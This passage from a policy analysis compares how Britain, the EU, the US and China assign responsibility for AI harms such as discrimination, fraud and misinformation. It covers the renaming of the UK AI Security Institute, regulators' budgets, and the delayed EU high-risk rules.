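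Ten days later Kyle defended the decision to Parliament. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI, and work on AI assurance (methods of checking that a system is trustworthy). In his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

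The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which included discrimination in one of the four test areas. Kyle may still have been right about how most of the staff spent their time. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both governments, also said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the Sunak government promised more work on bias than the institute ever planned to do.

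The government's next account was different again. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the institute had "increasingly concentrated" on national security, which implies that its focus had changed (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan, who was not a minister when Kyle made the decision, warned that his information was second-hand.

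The Ada Lovelace Institute objected on the day of the renaming. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, accepted that protecting national security was essential and praised the new work on crime. But Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as saying it was "unclear if there's still a plan" for the social harms the government had promised to address. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report as evidence that harm from bias was well established. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he also warned that more scandals like the Dutch one could turn the public against AI.

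Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, was worried about the AI Security Institute's partnership with the defense ministry's science laboratory. Khlaaf (2025) warned that "superficial scrutiny" could clear AI models for military use before they were ready, and wanted evaluators to be independent of industry. Kyle had announced the Security Institute's new name and a government agreement with Anthropic in the same press release. AI Now's statement did not mention bias, so making the Security Institute responsible for bias again would address one of Birtwistle's complaints but none of Khlaaf's.

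Kyle also added present harms to the institute's work, alongside catastrophic ones. He set up a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects include fraud and child sexual abuse, two harms that critics say governments neglect. The new boundary is roughly between crimes that people commit with AI and harm from its ordinary, often legal, use.

### What the institute has published since

The criminal misuse team took time to build. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute was advertising for someone to lead it, and UKTN (2025) reported that the institute had not yet decided how it would intervene against crime.

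A substantial study of the team's subject, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), had appeared by February 2026. Many earlier tests had given a model a single harmful request and scored the answer. Criminals can divide a job into a series of smaller requests, so the new tests used long exchanges that followed the steps of a crime. The institute ran about 20,000 evaluations on 14 language models. According to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), it found that text-based models gave little practical help with fraud. Open models without safeguards posed a higher risk than closed ones.

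The result is evidence against the idea that chatbots are teaching people to commit fraud, but it is weaker evidence about how much fraud AI causes. Text models cannot clone a voice or fake a video call, as the Arup fraudsters did. An experienced scammer may also want a model to save time rather than to teach them how to commit fraud. The study cites an experiment in which phishing emails written by AI deceived 11% of older volunteers. Someone who can send a million such emails would profit even at a much lower success rate.

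The institute also has no power to arrest anyone. Fraud is now on its list, but the police who would have to act on its findings may not be ready. A report by Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute found that British police lacked the tools to deal with AI-enabled crime, and called for a dedicated taskforce in the National Crime Agency (Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*).

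The institute also kept some of its work on AI's effects on society. In December 2025 its researchers and several university colleagues published experiments in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants, on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. Techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the same month the institute reported a survey in which about a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. Misinformation and psychological effects were both in the 2023 plan, so the institute dropped bias but kept working on other social harms.

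### Who handles bias in Britain

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a weak answer to Birtwistle's question. The government launched it in October 2023, before the institute opened, and offered up to £400,000 in total. Ministers had promised other work in addition to the challenge, so the challenge could hardly replace that work. The department later announced an £11 million fund for AI assurance, which covers far more than discrimination. Neither program gives anyone the power to investigate an employer.

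The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) does have that power. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described its position to the same parliamentary committee on February 4, 2026 (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). The commission enforces the Equality Act, which applies to private employers and businesses as well as public bodies. If it finds signs of discrimination by an AI system, it can demand the data behind the system.

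Stephenson said the difficulty was "less about powers" than about capacity. Governments had held the commission's budget at £17.1 million a year since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years, presumably after inflation. She expected a small increase the following year. The budget has to cover every kind of discrimination, most of which has nothing to do with AI. The £100 million that Sunak put into his AI taskforce would have funded the whole commission for almost six years. The government had said it would discuss future needs with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the commission.

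The commission's money helped an Uber Eats courier go to court after face recognition software, which was worse at recognizing Black faces, failed to recognize him and he could not log in to work. Stephenson said the courier could not have afforded to go to court without the commission's support. A courier the commission has never heard of would have the same legal rights but much less chance of using them.

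She also cited the tax authority, which used automated checks to look for parents who had left the country while claiming child benefit. In 63% of these cases the parents had not left permanently. Some had come home across the Irish land border, and others had never boarded their flight. Poor travel records may explain these errors better than AI does, but either way a parent would need help to challenge the decision.

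Two other regulators have more of what the commission lacks:

- The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law across the economy. Under new legislation it will be able to compel witnesses and make a company pay for a technical report on its AI system. Its powers depend on a system's use of personal data, which covers most hiring and credit programs.
- Ofcom has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Its powers cover particular services, so it can investigate Grok's sexualized images on X but not an employer's résumé screening.

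The regulator with the clearest duty to fight discrimination is short of money, while another regulator with dozens of AI specialists mostly has other duties. Ofcom's witness, Andrew Breeze, said the regulators had worked together on a project about fairness in AI, but he called it a "one-off".

Misinformation, the other social harm in Sunak's promise, has no regulator unless it breaks another law or harms children. Breeze said Parliament had deliberately left legal but false content for adults outside Ofcom's powers, and that he knew of no other British body that regulated it. No agency therefore took over this part of the institute's original task, though there are good reasons to keep officials from policing false statements.

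None of the three regulators can block the release of an AI product. Narayan defended this at the later hearing, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the internet than a medicine. Existing laws apply to it, and regulators mostly enforce them after release. The institute complements this enforcement by testing some models beforehand. But it no longer focuses on bias, so for discrimination the government has given up much of the advance checking that Narayan offered as reassurance.

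Narayan also told the committee that international discussion had moved toward harms people experience now, and he called Bletchley "a very insular, elite conversation". The unions had made a similar criticism to Sunak in 2023. But when Onwurah asked whether the government had checked for gaps in AI regulation, Narayan said he had not seen a single analysis of them. His main example of a gap was that online safety law left out some chatbots, and he said the government was seeking powers to fix this.

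At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" and found that nobody coordinated its enforcement (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Stephenson had wanted the government to fund the existing regulators first. Funding them would probably help sooner, because a new agency would need an act of Parliament and would then have to compete with Ofcom for engineers.

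The British evidence only partly supports the claim that security work displaced work on bias. The institute planned work on bias and published some, then stopped treating it as a focus, and the equality regulator received no matching increase. But neither Kyle nor his critics have shown that staff or money moved from bias to security. Even if money did move, some of it may have gone to fighting fraud and child abuse.

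### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union divided the work through its AI Act, which sets one group of duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and another for anyone who builds or uses AI in sensitive areas such as hiring. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how the model developers can meet their duties.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to always assess four "specified systemic risks": CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and "harmful manipulation" of large populations or important decision-makers. CSET notes that developers must also look for other systemic risks. They list possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and then decide which are systemic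 for their model.

That decision leaves a lot of room for judgment. A systemic risk has to be "specific to" the abilities of the most advanced models. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives lower scores to job applicants with foreign names. If older and weaker models do the same, the developer can argue that the bias is not specific to advanced AI and doesn't belong on the final list. That argument wouldn't work for the four specified risks, which developers must assess in any case. But the Code names "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk, so the developer would still have to consider it.

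The reporting rules are broader than the rules on assessing systemic risk. A developer has 15 days to report a serious incident in which its model led to a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, compared with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. A developer might therefore have to report discrimination that it was never required to assess as a systemic risk.

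The earlier third draft had treated rights more weakly, moving risks to fundamental rights, along with sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, into an appendix of "potential considerations". In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's charity 5Rights, the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 and others objected in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the European Commission. They said the change made investigating these risks optional. If a developer did not select discrimination, they argued, outside evaluators would have no reason to test for it, and companies building products on the model might never receive the relevant information.

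They also answered the argument that such risks belong to the finished product rather than the model. They said that developers' training choices affect the risk to people's rights. A biased model can pass the same fault to a hundred hiring products, whose makers may not be able to trace it. But whether an applicant loses a job depends on how the employer uses the score. Model developers can't control that, so checks for discrimination are needed both when a model is developed and when it is used.

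The groups got part of what they wanted. In the final version, developers "will draw upon" the examples, a firmer commitment than considering them. But the four risks that every signatory must assess still do not include discrimination or sexual images.

Leaving discrimination off that list matters more because the AI Act's second set of duties is not in force. These rules cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. They require developers, among other things, to examine their data for bias and design systems that people can oversee. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026.

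In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a plan to simplify digital regulation (Euronews, 2025). The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit software, now have until December 2, 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026).

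The delay may have a permanent effect. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 may therefore avoid duties that would have applied under the original timetable. Public authorities have a separate deadline.

The same amending law did more for other victims. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law also makes it easier for developers to process personal data to detect bias, and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger part in enforcement. The ban on sexual deepfake tools takes effect a year before the main rules on AI discrimination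 are due to start. California's governor made a similar choice in 2025, when he approved a deepfake bill and vetoed one on automated firing.

In the meantime, European anti-discrimination and data protection laws still apply. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority under data protection law over the childcare benefits scandal, but only after the damage was done. The high-risk rules were supposed to expose such faults before they hurt anyone.

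### Putting every harm on one list

A government can also put present harms and catastrophic risks in a single unranked list. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI that describes twelve risks in alphabetical order. CBRN weapons therefore come first, harmful bias sixth and abusive sexual content eleventh. Loss of control and job losses have no separate entries. The profile suggests actions for each risk, so a company using it would find guidance on both bias and bioweapons in the same document.

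But the profile that lists discrimination alongside bioweapons is voluntary, and NIST cannot punish a company that ignores it. Enforcement against discrimination belongs to the courts and to other agencies, whose priorities changed under a new government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", in which a rule that looks neutral does disproportionate harm to one group. Hiring software often discriminates in this way, without being told to reject anyone because of race or age. Applicants can still sue, as Derek Mobley did. In July 2025 the White House's AI plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's broader framework for AI risk.

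China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its main additions. The framework now discusses falling demand for labor and warns that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. To prevent this, it recommends keeping sensitive material out of training data. It also proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations in which people might lose control of a system. According to Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, the framework lists bias as a technical fault, alongside weak robustness and poor interpretability.

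This framework is not binding either, though Chinese officials can turn advice into rules more quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of AI and the internet, guided the work. Four months after the first version, the standards body that issued it published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Regulators for individual industries are supposed to adapt the grades, which depend on how capable a system is, what it does and how widely people use it.

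Sheehan and Singer infer the government's priorities from its binding rules, since the list does not show which risks matter most to it. They conclude that the rules' main purpose has been to control politically sensitive content, with discrimination, privacy and jobs as secondary concerns. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do require companies to prevent discrimination. But the agency that enforces them also censors the internet, so it can decide both whether to punish a company for a biased system and whether the public hears about it.

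### Powers and staff compared

The table compares the bodies that could act on harms outside the main AI safety programs. Where a single list covers all harms, it compares the bodies that could act on discrimination.

| Place and harm | Who can act | Main obstacle in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, discrimination | EHRC, and the Information Commissioner's Office where personal data is involved | EHRC has little money, and neither can block a release |
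| UK, legal misinformation | No regulator, except to protect children | Parliament chose not to give Ofcom the power |
| EU, discrimination | Courts and national authorities under existing law | The main AI rules start in December 2027 |
| EU, sexual deepfakes | Authorities that enforce the AI Act | The ban applies only from December 2, 2026 |
| US, discrimination | Federal agencies and private lawsuits | Agencies have orders to give many such cases low priority |
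| China, discrimination | Cyberspace Administration | Political content comes first |

All four places have a body with legal power to act on discrimination, so critics are wrong if they say that no law applies to it. They are right that the protection is often weak, but the causes and remedies differ. The EHRC needs money, which the British government could provide in its next budget. European regulators need rules that legislators have written but postponed. More staff would achieve little at the American agencies while those agencies have orders to focus on other matters.

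Job loss fits this scheme badly because an employer who replaces workers with software usually breaks no law, so a regulator would have nothing to enforce. Narayan said his responsibilities included a unit on the future of work. Such a unit can track which jobs are disappearing, but finance ministries and legislatures decide on retraining, unemployment benefits and taxes, and they seldom appear in official plans for AI safety.
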